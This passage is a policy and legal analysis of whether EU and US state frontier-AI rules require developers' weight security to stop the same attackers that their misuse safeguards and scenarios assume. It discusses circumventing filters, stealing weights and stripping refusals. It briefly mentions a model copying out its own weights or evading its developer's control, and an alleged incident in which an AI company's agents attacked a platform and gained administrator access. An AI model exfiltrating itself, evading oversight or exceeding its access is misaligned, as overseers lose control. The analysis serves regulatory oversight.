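Appendix 3.3 covers tests of the safeguards themselves. The more a developer relies on a safeguard to make a risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it has to test it, including under adversarial pressure. For example, a model's filters need a great deal of testing if only they prevent it from helping with a weapon, but little if the model couldn't help anyway. The developer must also consider whether anyone has already got around the safeguards and how likely the safeguards are to become less effective.

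The elicitation standard in Appendix 3.2, including its reference to misuse actors, should also apply to safeguard tests. Appendix 3.3 doesn't repeat that reference, but it treats safeguard tests as model evaluations, which the standard covers. Without it, a developer could use expert methods to measure how dangerous a model is and only a beginner's methods to test its filters.

This testing duty applies only to the safeguards. Developers test weight security under Appendix 4, against the attackers in their Security Goal. A company might have one team imitate a state-backed group trying to get past its filters, and another imitate ten criminals breaking into its servers. Both protections could pass even if no one tested whether the state-backed group could break into the servers.

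### The decision to proceed

Commitment 4 joins the two duties in one decision. For each of the four listed risks, a developer must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. One tier might begin when a model can talk a trained biologist through a difficult laboratory step, and the next when it can do the same for someone without training.

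The developer must also describe, in general terms, the safety and security mitigations it would need at each tier in its Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out its overall approach to risk. A reader can therefore compare the planned filters with the planned weight security at the same tier. However, the framework doesn't have to name the attackers that each measure should stop.

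The company writes the criteria for acceptable risk and applies them to its own model. It has to justify the criteria, but the Code sets no common limit. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (2026), from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks. Their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, which makes the results hard to compare. Its priorities include having developers link each capability threshold to a named response and report how well their safeguards withstand attempts at biological misuse.

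Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after testing, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and the possibility that someone circumvents or disables its "safety and security mitigations." This is the clearest place in the Code where a developer has to consider failures of security and misuse safeguards together.

Theft matters for the size of this margin because it can defeat several safeguards at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 10% chance each of overcoming the model's refusals, beating the filters and escaping the monitoring. If these chances are independent, the developer would estimate a 0.1% chance that the attacker overcomes all three. But if the attacker also has a 2% chance of stealing the weights, the chance of losing all three is about 2%, some twenty times that estimate.

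Under Measure 4.2, a developer may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add "safety and/or security mitigations," and assess the risks again before continuing.

These remedies work differently against misuse and theft. If a developer restricts sales, fewer customers can misuse the model, but the weights remain on its servers, where they can still be stolen. To reduce the harm from theft, the developer has to secure the weights better, make the model less dangerous or delete the copies. The decision also covers development, so a company may have to act before it has any customers, because its weights may already be worth stealing.

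"And/or" lets the developer choose which protection to strengthen. A company that adds filters when the problem is weak security should discover its mistake in the second assessment, but only if that assessment covers theft.

Competition can also influence the decision. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office and the Code's signatories discussed "marginal-risk" clauses at a July 2026 meeting. Under these clauses, a developer might change its safety approach because competitors have released more capable but possibly unsafe models. A developer could use the same reasoning to play down theft, by arguing that a stolen copy would add little to what criminals can already get. The AI Office said developers should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

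### Whether the Code requires consistent assumptions

No measure in the Code requires the Security Goal to cover the misuse actors in a developer's scenarios. It is less clear whether the Code implies this.

The best argument for linking the duty to prevent misuse with security is that Commitments 5 and 6 both require mitigations that ensure risks are acceptable under Commitment 4. A developer can hardly show this for biological misuse if the group it fears could steal the weights and avoid the safeguards. Even if its filters would stop that group, the developer also needs to explain how it addresses theft.

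The list of risk sources in Appendix 1.3.3 supports this. It includes vulnerability to guardrail removal and model theft, poor infrastructure security, and the capacity of malicious actors. An analysis that leaves out the route from theft to misuse ignores most of these. The safety margin also applies to every risk and must take account of both risk sources and failures of security. A developer would therefore gain little by arguing that Measure 2.1 requires it to analyse sources only for the risks it finds itself, and not for biological weapons, which are on the Code's list automatically.

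The Code's recitals also support an implied duty, because they call for reading every measure in light of the purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) shows how a lawyer might do this for Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for risk. It draws on the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text, the purpose, proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have practical effect.

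These methods give different answers when applied to the Security Goal. The wording does not require the two sets of attackers to match. The purpose favours such a duty, since a safeguard does little to reduce the risk if an expected attacker can avoid it by stealing the weights. Proportionality favours some flexibility, because security against a state can cost far more than a better filter.

Recital 115 of the AI Act is the best evidence that lawmakers saw misuse and theft as one problem. According to the European Commission's *Recital 115* page, cybersecurity protection against risks from "malicious use or attacks" should duly consider dangers including accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, "circumvention of safety measures" and model theft. The recital therefore treats both bypassing a model's safeguards and stealing the model as cybersecurity matters, and connects both to malicious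 use.

But recital 115 can't fully support the argument by itself, because in EU law a recital helps to interpret a duty but can't create one. This recital calls only for due consideration, and it doesn't specify which attackers a developer should plan for. The Code also separates topics that the recital groups together. It cites the recital for Commitment 6 but not for Commitment 5, and it covers circumvention in Measure 5.1, under "adversarial pressure," rather than in Commitment 6.

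The strongest argument against an implied duty is that Measure 6.1 doesn't refer to the scenarios under Measure 2.2. The drafters included such a reference in Appendix 3.2, which requires testers to match the misuse actors in those scenarios, and they could have done the same in Measure 6.1. Instead, they required developers to take account of "at least" the model's current and expected capabilities, which allows developers to consider misuse actors as well but doesn't oblige them to.

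The Goal and the scenarios also use different standards of likelihood. A scenario describes how a risk "might" materialise, while the Goal covers attackers who are "expected." A careful developer may write a scenario about an unlikely group because the harm would be enormous, but it would be odd to treat the group as an expected attacker for that reason. The group might also be good at biology but poor at hacking. For example, a government-funded weapons laboratory doesn't necessarily have the help of that government's intelligence service.

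A strict duty, under which every attacker in a scenario automatically raised the security requirement, could also give developers a reason to write scenarios about weaker attackers. If they did, they would test their models with less skilled elicitation, and the AI Office would learn less about what a strong group could do. The definition of the weapons risk limits this, but the word "appropriate" still leaves developers plenty of room in choosing scenarios.

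On balance, the Code doesn't require the attackers in a developer's scenarios to match those in its Goal, but it does require the developer to account for any mismatch. If the scenarios include a capable group, the developer's acceptance decision has to address theft by that group. The developer can either include the group in its Goal or show why the remaining risk is acceptable without doing so. This is weaker than requiring the attackers to match, because the developer can give a good explanation instead of improving its security.

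### A state-backed group and a Goal that stops short

A hypothetical company has a new model that can help trained virologists with the hardest steps in making a pathogen. In one of the company's biological scenarios, twenty scientists and engineers have a year, €5 million, and a government that funds and protects them. The company says that its filters, account monitoring and user vetting would stop them. In its Security Goal, the company covers insiders and the outside attacker described in the glossary, and states that it expects no other threat actors.

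The company must explain its position in the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. Measures 7.2 and 7.3 contain the relevant information, but the report covers attackers who misuse the model and those who steal its weights in different parts.

| Part of the Model Report | What the company has to include | What the AI Office could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Risk modelling and estimates (7.3) | The results of its modelling, and a comparison of the risk with protections in place and with the model fully elicited | Did the modelling include theft by the state-backed group, and how likely was it? |
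| Safeguards (7.3) | Every safeguard, how it meets Measure 5.1, and its limitations | Which safeguards would still work on a stolen copy? |
| Weight security (7.3) | The Security Goal, the measures, and how they meet it | Why is a group in the biological scenario not an expected threat to the weights? |
| Reasons for proceeding (7.2) | A detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin | Does the margin allow for losing all the server-side safeguards at once? |
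| Limits of the justification (7.2) | Foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold | Which signs of the group's interest in the weights would change the decision? |

The comparison in the first row is especially useful. In the fully elicited model, testers have brought out the model's abilities as far as they can, including by further training. This is close to what a competent thief would have after removing the refusals. If the company rates the biological risk as low with its protections and severe with the model fully elicited, the difference is roughly the protection that theft would remove. The AI Office can then ask how the company knows that the state-backed group won't steal the model and strip out its protections.

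Suppose the company considers the risk acceptable if this group has at most a 1% chance a year of getting the model's help, and it estimates a 0.5% chance that the group beats the safeguards. If the chance of theft is 5%, the combined chance is between 5% and 5.5%, and the company fails its own test even before it adds a safety margin. Better filters can't bring the combined chance down to 1%, because the chance of theft alone is higher than that. With the current safeguards, the combined chance is certain to stay within the limit only if the chance of theft falls to 0.5% or less.

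The Code allows a company to describe risk in words instead of doing such arithmetic. The company could report that misuse by the group is "unlikely" and, separately, that its security meets the Goal. Both statements might be true even if the total risk was too high, and an official who read them separately would have no reason to suspect a problem.

If the AI Office pressed the point, the company could argue, among other things, that the group is unable to steal the weights. This would be a good answer if there were evidence that the group has no skilled hackers and that its government wouldn't help it, but a poor one if that government runs a large hacking programme. €5 million would also buy a good deal of help from criminals. The group could also bribe an employee, so the company would need to explain how its measures against insiders would cope with a bribe of that size.

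The company could instead say that its security is stronger than its Goal suggests and would probably stop the group. In that case it should raise the Goal, because otherwise it would be relying on security it hadn't committed to maintain. Raising the Goal would create that commitment and require the company to explain how its measures achieve that level.

A third possible answer is that theft would make little difference, because the group's scientists could manage without the model or use one that is already public. That could be true, but then it is hard to see why the company included the group in its scenario or why it vets biologists so carefully.

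The easiest response would be to delete the state-backed group from the scenario in the next version of the report. This would make the two sets of attackers consistent but would not improve safety. The AI Office could object that the weapons risk includes increasing the impact capable attackers achieve. It could also ask what had changed, since an updated Model Report must include a log of the changes and the reasons for them.

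The company would do better to reduce the danger from a stolen copy. It might remove the most hazardous biology from the training data, or keep that knowledge in a separate, more closely guarded model that only a few vetted institutions can use. Both options would make legitimate research harder, because researchers need much of the same knowledge. The Code's recitals encourage methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical capabilities.

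The company must also state the conditions under which its justification would fail. Conditions that give some warning, such as a theft at a competitor, an intrusion that investigators trace to the government in question, or a sharp fall in the cost of attacks, are much more useful than the theft of the company's own weights, because it couldn't get them back. Under Measure 7.6, the company should update its report if one of the listed conditions occurs. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. Attackers can become much more capable while the model stays the same, so the listed conditions matter more than the six-month schedule.

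### What guidance could settle

The AI Office could resolve much of this without changing the Code, by issuing a sentence of guidance explaining that "other expected threat actors" normally include the misuse actors in a developer's own scenarios. Signatories recognise that they should interpret the safety and security chapter in accordance with AI Office guidance on the Act, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the office may issue guidance to clarify the Code's concepts. Changing the text would be slower, because the Commission would have to invite signatories to sign the new version, and they can withdraw at any time.

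The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs said in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page that they wanted the AI Office to provide guidance continually as circumstances changed. They drafted the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. With so few, the office could also question each company about its own scenarios and Goal.

The published accounts of its work so far concern other questions. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the safety discussion on 17 July 2026 covered marginal-risk clauses and the monitoring of models after release. The article doesn't mention the Security Goal. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on who should carry out external testing of models. Those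 results could improve the testing of safeguards, but they don't settle which attackers weight security should cover.

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The office could later ask them to list the attackers in their misuse scenarios beside those in their Security Goal and explain each difference.

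Such a request would fit Martino Lena's proposal, in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026), for a public taxonomy of the choices developers make about what counts as safe and when to stop testing. Lena argues that these choices are consequential, but developers don't have to disclose them as choices. The taxonomy would make them visible without dictating them. Disclosing adversary assumptions this way would take little extra work, since a developer that follows the Code has already written both parts of the comparison.

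Disclosure alone wouldn't strengthen a weak Security Goal, and publishing the details could show thieves which attackers a company isn't prepared for. The AI Office could receive the full comparison in confidence while the public sees a summary. Companies that haven't signed the Code don't have to write a Security Goal. But GovAI notes that the Code also informs how the Commission assesses their alternative ways of complying, so the AI Office could reasonably ask them the same question.

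## What California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish

The California, New York and Illinois laws require a large developer to write down how it deals with catastrophic risk, publish the document and act on it. Unlike the EU Code, they don't require the developer to judge whether a model's risks are acceptable before selling it. Whether its weight security and misuse safeguards are designed to stop the same attackers therefore depends mostly on what the developer chooses to write.

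The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework covering ten subjects. New York and Illinois have copied this wording. Once the relevant duties take effect, a company that doesn't follow its own framework will therefore be violating the law in all three states.

The leading companies already had such frameworks, but they could abandon a promise without breaking any frontier AI statute. The office of Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, described the bill as codifying these voluntary commitments to create a level playing field. A developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

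None of the three laws sets a technical standard. They don't list required controls as the Code's Appendix 4 does, specify a minimum level of attacker that security must withstand, or limit the acceptable chance of harm. California's findings, the introductory passages that explain a statute's purpose, give the aim as "more transparency" and add that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care." New York's findings are almost the same. Both legislatures therefore treated due care as something transparency would encourage, and did not make it a duty.

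There was a reasonable case for requiring disclosure instead of setting a standard. Experts disagreed about what would keep a foreign government from stealing a model, and they had not agreed on a test for safeguards against biological misuse. A standard written into law in 2025 could have been the wrong one. Governor Gavin Newsom had also vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. But outsiders can use disclosures to compare two companies only if both disclose the same things, and the laws don't require either company to say which attackers it is defending against.

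### The clauses side by side

Five of the ten subjects bear directly on misuse and theft. The three states describe them in nearly identical words.

| Subject | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois | Attackers specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of description | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail," how the developer "handles" each subject | As in California | Not applicable |
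| Risk thresholds | Item 2: defining and assessing thresholds that show whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk | Item (b): same | Item 2: same | None |
| Mitigations | Item 3: applying mitigations based on the results of those assessments | Item (c): same | Item 3: same | None |
| Review | Item 4: reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of mitigations when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company | Item (d): same | Item 4: same | None |
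| Outside assessment | Item 5: using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks and how well mitigations work | Item (e): same | Item 5: same | None |
| Weight security | Item 7: cybersecurity practices to protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer | Item (g): same | Item 7: same | "Internal or external parties," of any strength |

The other five subjects are the use of standards, updates to the framework, responses to serious incidents, internal governance, and risks from the developer's own use of its models.

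The phrase "internal or external parties" covers everyone from a teenager with a borrowed hacking tool to a foreign intelligence service, but the clause doesn't specify how strong an attacker the practices should stop, and it includes no test of whether they work. A company that relies on passwords and a company working towards SL4 both have cybersecurity practices to describe. States are external parties, but it would be a stretch to argue that the clause therefore requires protection against them.

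The clause covers modification and transfer of the weights but, unlike the EU duty, does not cover an intruder who only runs the model on the developer's own servers. A developer could therefore leave such intrusions out of the cybersecurity part of its framework, although it might still have to address them as a catastrophic risk. The drafters could easily have covered these intrusions in the clause, because the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident begins with "unauthorized access."

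The laws also don't specify whether a "party" can be an AI model. The EU Code explicitly treats a model that copies out its own weights as an insider. In the state laws, such copying fits better under risks from internal use, which include a model getting around the developer's oversight.

The mitigation clause is based on what a model can do and does not mention who might misuse it. If a company finds that its model can give expert-level help with a pathogen, it could add a filter designed to stop a curious student or one designed to stop a team of trained virologists, and either would count as a mitigation. The Code also requires that testers match the skill of the misuse actors in the developer's scenarios, and the states have no equivalent requirement.

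The word "mitigations" is also undefined. It might mean only deployment safeguards or also include weight security. The separate item on cybersecurity favours the narrower meaning, since that item would otherwise add little. But lawmakers could also have listed cybersecurity separately to make sure that every framework covered an especially important mitigation. Under the narrower meaning, a company could complete both its pre-release review and its outside assessment without looking at weight security.

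The clause on outside assessment requires a company to describe its approach to using third parties, but the company could answer that it rarely uses them. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that includes "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved," which could be none.

The transparency report adds some detail about each model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the other steps they took under the framework. The report may show that a company found a biological risk and added filters, but the company doesn't have to say whom it expected the filters to stop, or whether the same people could steal the model.

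### The definition of catastrophic risk

All of these duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk," which all three states define as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model.

The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

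- It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The second item covers cyberattacks and the crimes only when there is no meaningful human oversight. The first item, weapons assistance, has no such condition, so human misuse of a model falls mainly under it.

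The word "storage" is the clearest basis for including theft in the definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a *developer's* storage, use or deployment, so a thief's use of the model doesn't count by itself. But a model file can't hurt anyone unless it is run, so storing it can pose a risk only if someone could take it or tamper with it, or if the model could get out. A developer that stores a dangerous model badly may therefore create a catastrophic risk even if it never sells access to the model.

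The weapons item doesn't limit who receives the model's help, so the recipient can be a thief as well as a customer. The developer's conduct must "materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the only cause. A thief's deliberate crime therefore doesn't automatically take the risk outside the definition, provided that the theft was foreseeable.

The following hypothetical events show where the limits probably lie.

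| Event | Inside the definition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A customer beats the filters and gets expert help with a pathogen, which kills 60 people | Yes | Weapons assistance through the developer's deployment |
| A thief copies the weights, removes the refusals and gets the same help, with the same result | Probably | Weapons assistance through the developer's storage |
| A criminal group leaves a stolen model to attack hospitals by itself, and 60 people die | Probably | Unsupervised cyberattack through the developer's storage |
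| The group closely directs the stolen model throughout the same attack | Probably not | Humans meaningfully oversee the attack |
| A rival steals the weights and undercuts the developer's prices | No | The model does none of the listed things |

The fourth case leaves a large gap because many criminals will want to supervise an expensive attack. The EU Code counts large-scale cyberattacks as a systemic risk whether or not a human supervises them. A developer could comply with the state laws without planning for hackers who use its model as a closely supervised tool. It would then make no assumptions about those hackers that anyone could compare with its weight security.

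The definition also excludes risks from information that a model gives out if similar information is publicly available from a source "other than a foundation model," meaning a general-purpose model of this kind. A developer can cite a textbook to claim this exclusion, but not a competitor's model that gives the same answers. This is stricter than the marginal-risk reasoning that some developers use in Europe. However, a developer might still argue that the extra danger from its own model isn't "material," a term for which the laws set no numerical threshold.

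### Whether theft counts when a developer reviews its mitigations

Because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from storing a model, a framework should address theft in more than its cybersecurity section. The law defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. Its review clause requires the developer to describe how it judges whether its mitigations are adequate, which most naturally means adequate against those risks. A company that reviews only whether customers can get around its filters has checked its mitigations for deployment but not for storage.

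This reading supports counting theft but doesn't require consistent assumptions. The assessments that trigger mitigations concern a model's capabilities. The likelihood of theft depends on the developer's buildings, staff and networks, and the clauses don't require developers to estimate it. A company could find that its model is dangerous, add both misuse filters and security against theft, and never work out which groups could get past each of them.

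The timing of the review is also a problem. Developers conduct it as part of deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively within the company, but they start storing the weights earlier, when they save the first useful version. A developer that trains a dangerous model and then shelves it might never reach the point at which its framework calls for a review, even though the weights remain worth stealing.

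Under SB 53, a review that finds a serious gap has no fixed legal consequence. The company describes how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards, and its own framework determines what happens if they are inadequate. A company that commits in its framework to delaying the release has to delay it, but one that commits only to having senior managers consider the findings can still release the model after they do.

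New York's law preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm. After a theft, a company would naturally blame the thief. But this provision concerns responsibility for harm that has already happened, so it doesn't remove theft from the foreseeable risks that a framework has to manage beforehand.

### Enforcing a developer's own promises

A developer could create a duty of consistency by promising in its framework not to deploy a model unless its weight security could withstand every group that its safeguards are meant to stop. The promise would be enforceable because SB 53 requires the developer to comply with its framework. A less explicit promise could also help. If the framework commits the developer to "adequate protection against relevant threat actors," the Attorney General could argue that a group in the developer's own misuse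 tests is also relevant to theft.

The rule binds companies only to the promises they publish, so it gives their lawyers a reason to remove specific ones. A promise that names a capable attacker is easier to breach than one about "industry-leading security." The law partly counteracts this by requiring companies to justify material changes, but that requirement doesn't cover promises they never published.

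An early dispute shows how much a framework's wording matters. According to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026), OpenAI rejected an allegation by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, that it had broken SB 53 by failing to keep its own safety commitments when it launched a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model the company's first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in its framework.

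The dispute was about whether a company had kept its commitments, and SB 53 clearly covers failures to do so. Outsiders can't use this duty to challenge whether the commitments were strong enough. The watchdog can't sue under the statute because only the Attorney General can, but its allegation shows that outsiders can read a framework closely enough to look for breaches. They could do the same with adversary assumptions if frameworks contained them.

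### Misleading claims about safety

SB 53 prohibits any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. New York and Illinois have the same rules. These rules could penalise some mismatches between a company's claims and its practices, depending on what it claims.

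A company might announce, "Our protections prevent state-backed groups from using our models to build biological weapons." If its security staff have warned that these groups could steal the weights, the announcement is misleading about how the company manages the risk as a whole, even if its filters passed every test against such groups. The Attorney General would have a good case, especially if the executives who approved the wording had read the warning.

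Now suppose the company writes, "Our filters withstood testing by teams comparable to state-backed groups. Our weight security does not aim to stop such groups." Both sentences are true, and together they show the gap between the company's filters and its weight security. The Attorney General would have no reason to object under the prohibition. Because the prohibition applies to statements, in practice it encourages companies to be candid about such a gap or to say nothing.

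Many real claims will fall between these examples. A company might publish only the sentence about its filters. Readers could reasonably take it to mean that state-backed groups can't get the model's help, when the company has only shown that they can't get it through the public service. Whether omitting theft makes the sentence misleading would depend on context, such as whether the cybersecurity section a few pages later makes the limits clear.

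A company that has never compared its two sets of attackers may sincerely believe its public claims. To qualify for the exception for good-faith statements that were "reasonable under the circumstances," it would also have to show that its belief was reasonable. That should become harder as more people in the industry understand that a thief can avoid server-side safeguards, but a small developer with little security expertise might succeed.

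California has already sued over misleading safety claims, although the case has a different subject. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in November, after a July attack by OpenAI's experimental agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own internal policies.

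The caption of the complaint cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. SB 53 leaves such laws in place because its duties add to those under other laws. The act's good-faith exception applies only to its own ban on misleading statements, so a company that avoids liability under SB 53 could still face a claim under an older law over the same statement.

Two of the complaint's allegations bear on weight security. The first is that OpenAI puts safeguards in its public models but deliberately omits or removes them while training and experimenting. If so, a thief who took an experimental version wouldn't need to train away its refusals. If a developer keeps versions without safeguards, a public statement about how well its released model resists misuse is a poor guide to what a thief could get. The second allegation is that OpenAI's own agents obtained administrator-level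 access to critical company systems. No court has ruled on these claims, and neither concerns stolen weights.

### Standards that name an attacker

Every framework must also describe the developer's approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices." SB 53 doesn't list any standards or require a company to follow a particular one, so a company might describe its approach as reviewing the available documents each year and taking what it finds useful. If a recognised standard required developers to plan for the same attackers in both misuse and theft, though, this duty would put pressure on companies to adopt it or explain their approach.

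The available documents also cover only part of the problem, because RAND's scale deals with theft and there is no agreed equivalent for biological misuse. A framework could incorporate the best material on each subject and still describe thieves by their budget and misusers by whether they have a biology degree. Readers then couldn't tell which group was more capable.

Adopting a standard can still have legal effects. If a developer writes in its framework that it will maintain SL3, it has committed itself to stopping the criminal groups and insiders in RAND's definition. If it promises there to meet the Security Goal it set under the EU Code, California could treat a failure to do so as a breach of the framework, even though SB 53 doesn't mention the EU Code.

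Such references would help regulators most if they identified the standard, the level and the models covered. A vague statement such as "We align with leading international frameworks" gives the Attorney General little to enforce, which is why a cautious company might prefer it.

### An honest framework with a gap

These routes still allow a framework to plan openly for stronger adversaries in its misuse safeguards than in its protections against theft. For example, a large developer whose model can help trained scientists make a pathogen could promise filters and account monitoring that can withstand a team of ten specialists with a year and several million dollars. In the framework's cybersecurity section, the developer could promise encryption, access controls and staff training, and state that these should stop individual criminals but might not stop an organised group.

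The company reviews both protections before release, hires outside testers for the filters, publishes an accurate summary of the results, and keeps every promise it made. When a reporter asks about theft, it repeats that an organised group might steal the weights. The ten specialists could hire hackers to do this, so the company's assumptions are plainly inconsistent, but it still seems to have complied with SB 53.

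The Attorney General could respond that the document isn't a frontier AI framework. SB 53 defines a framework as containing protocols to "mitigate" catastrophic risks, including risks from storage, and courts must interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes. On this view, protocols don't mitigate the risk if the developer knowingly leaves the easier route open.

This argument is much weaker here than against a framework that ignored theft, where it might work. The company has described measures that reduce the risk of theft, and mitigating a risk usually means reducing it, not removing it. The instruction to interpret the law liberally also helps less than it seems to, because the purpose stated in the findings is transparency, and this company has been transparent. A court that required SL3, or security that matches the attackers' abilities, would have to supply a standard that the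 legislature left out.

US state law therefore doesn't require consistent adversary assumptions. A developer should include theft among the catastrophic risks it manages, must keep its promises, and may not mislead the public about the result. The EU Code goes further by requiring a signatory to justify proceeding despite the gap, which California doesn't require of a company that has disclosed it.

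A company that publicly admits its security can't stop organised groups gives customers, investors and officials useful information. But the admission doesn't protect anyone if such a group steals the model. The people harmed may never have been customers, so they couldn't have influenced the company by buying from someone else.

### What New York adds

New York lawmakers replaced much of the original RAISE text with California's but kept several of the original provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended law was chaptered (entered in the state's statutes) on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session*.

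The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A company could describe its approach to security by listing principles such as defence in depth and continuous improvement, but to describe in detail how it handles security, it should explain what it does.

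The explanation New York requires could reasonably include the attackers a company plans for, since it is hard to describe in detail how a company chooses its security measures without mentioning whom they are supposed to stop. But New York doesn't list attackers among the required details, so a thorough account of encryption, access rights and staff checks might be enough. Developers may also redact details that would endanger their cybersecurity. Still, New York's wording gives officials a better basis than California's for asking which attackers a company plans for.

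Many companies will probably try to use one document in both California and New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advises developers to consider whether they can build on their existing frameworks. If companies write the document to satisfy New York, readers in California will also get the extra detail New York requires.

New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's identity, offices, contacts and major owners, including everyone who owns 5% or more of a privately held company. The company must renew it at least every two years. Officials might notice an investor with ties to a foreign government, which could matter for insider threats, but the statement doesn't cover security measures.

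The law authorises the office that receives these statements to write rules. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency, and one example in the law is requiring developers to send it their frameworks. Without such a rule, the office can read the published framework, but the developer has no general duty to send it the full version.

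This is the most practical way for a state to get consistent assumptions without a new statute. The office could require the same comparison of misusers and thieves for every capability threshold that the EU's AI Office could request from signatories. This requirement would concern information, so it should fit within the power to add reporting requirements. Requiring every developer to reach SL4 would be much harder to justify, because it would set a security standard in a law whose other duties are about disclosure.

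The value of such a comparison would depend on how specifically developers described the groups. A developer could use "sophisticated actors" for both weight security and misuse safeguards, which would look consistent but mean almost nothing. The rule would therefore need to require developers to describe the groups by the same measures for both protections, such as team size and budget.

SB 53 gives California's agencies no comparable power. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers covered, but adding subjects to the framework would require the legislature to change the law. From 2028, New York's office will produce an annual report that can recommend amendments, including changes it has no power to make through its own rules.

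Federal opposition may discourage ambitious rules. President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) suggests that the California and New York laws could be prime targets. Requiring a short comparison drawn from documents developers already have would be easier to defend as minimally burdensome than requiring new security controls.

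### What Illinois adds

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

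The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes no further than California's law in requiring developers to secure weights. It repeats the clause on "internal or external parties" word for word and uses the milder term "approaches." Its definition of catastrophic risk also includes "storage," so the same arguments apply for and against counting theft. Large developers must have a framework from 1 January 2028.

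Illinois differs mainly in requiring an annual independent audit. This requirement starts on the same date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the section of the law that covers framework duties, transparency reports and the ban on misleading statements.

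To protect the auditor's independence, the law bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and bars the developer from making payment depend on the results. The auditor gets the materials reasonably needed for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits make sense for documents that would help a thief, but they slow detailed checking.

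At the end, the auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material departures and the reasons for them, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. This gives the public an outside opinion on whether the company kept its promises, while in California the public mostly has to trust the company.

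An auditor could find that a company promised to encrypt its weights and left an unencrypted copy on a researcher's laptop, or that it skipped a review before releasing a model. But the auditor only checks whether the company followed its own framework. If the company whose misuse plan covers ten specialists and whose security plan covers lone criminals kept all its promises, the auditor would have to report that it had followed its framework, despite the mismatch between the two plans.

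The auditor also has to consider whether the company's claims about catastrophic risk are accurate, because the ban on misleading statements is in the same section as the framework duties. An auditor who can see both the misuse tests and the security records could notice that a public claim about stopping state-backed groups depends on those groups not stealing the model. Few outsiders would have enough information to discover this. The company could then correct the claim without improving its security, but the public would at least know about the gap.

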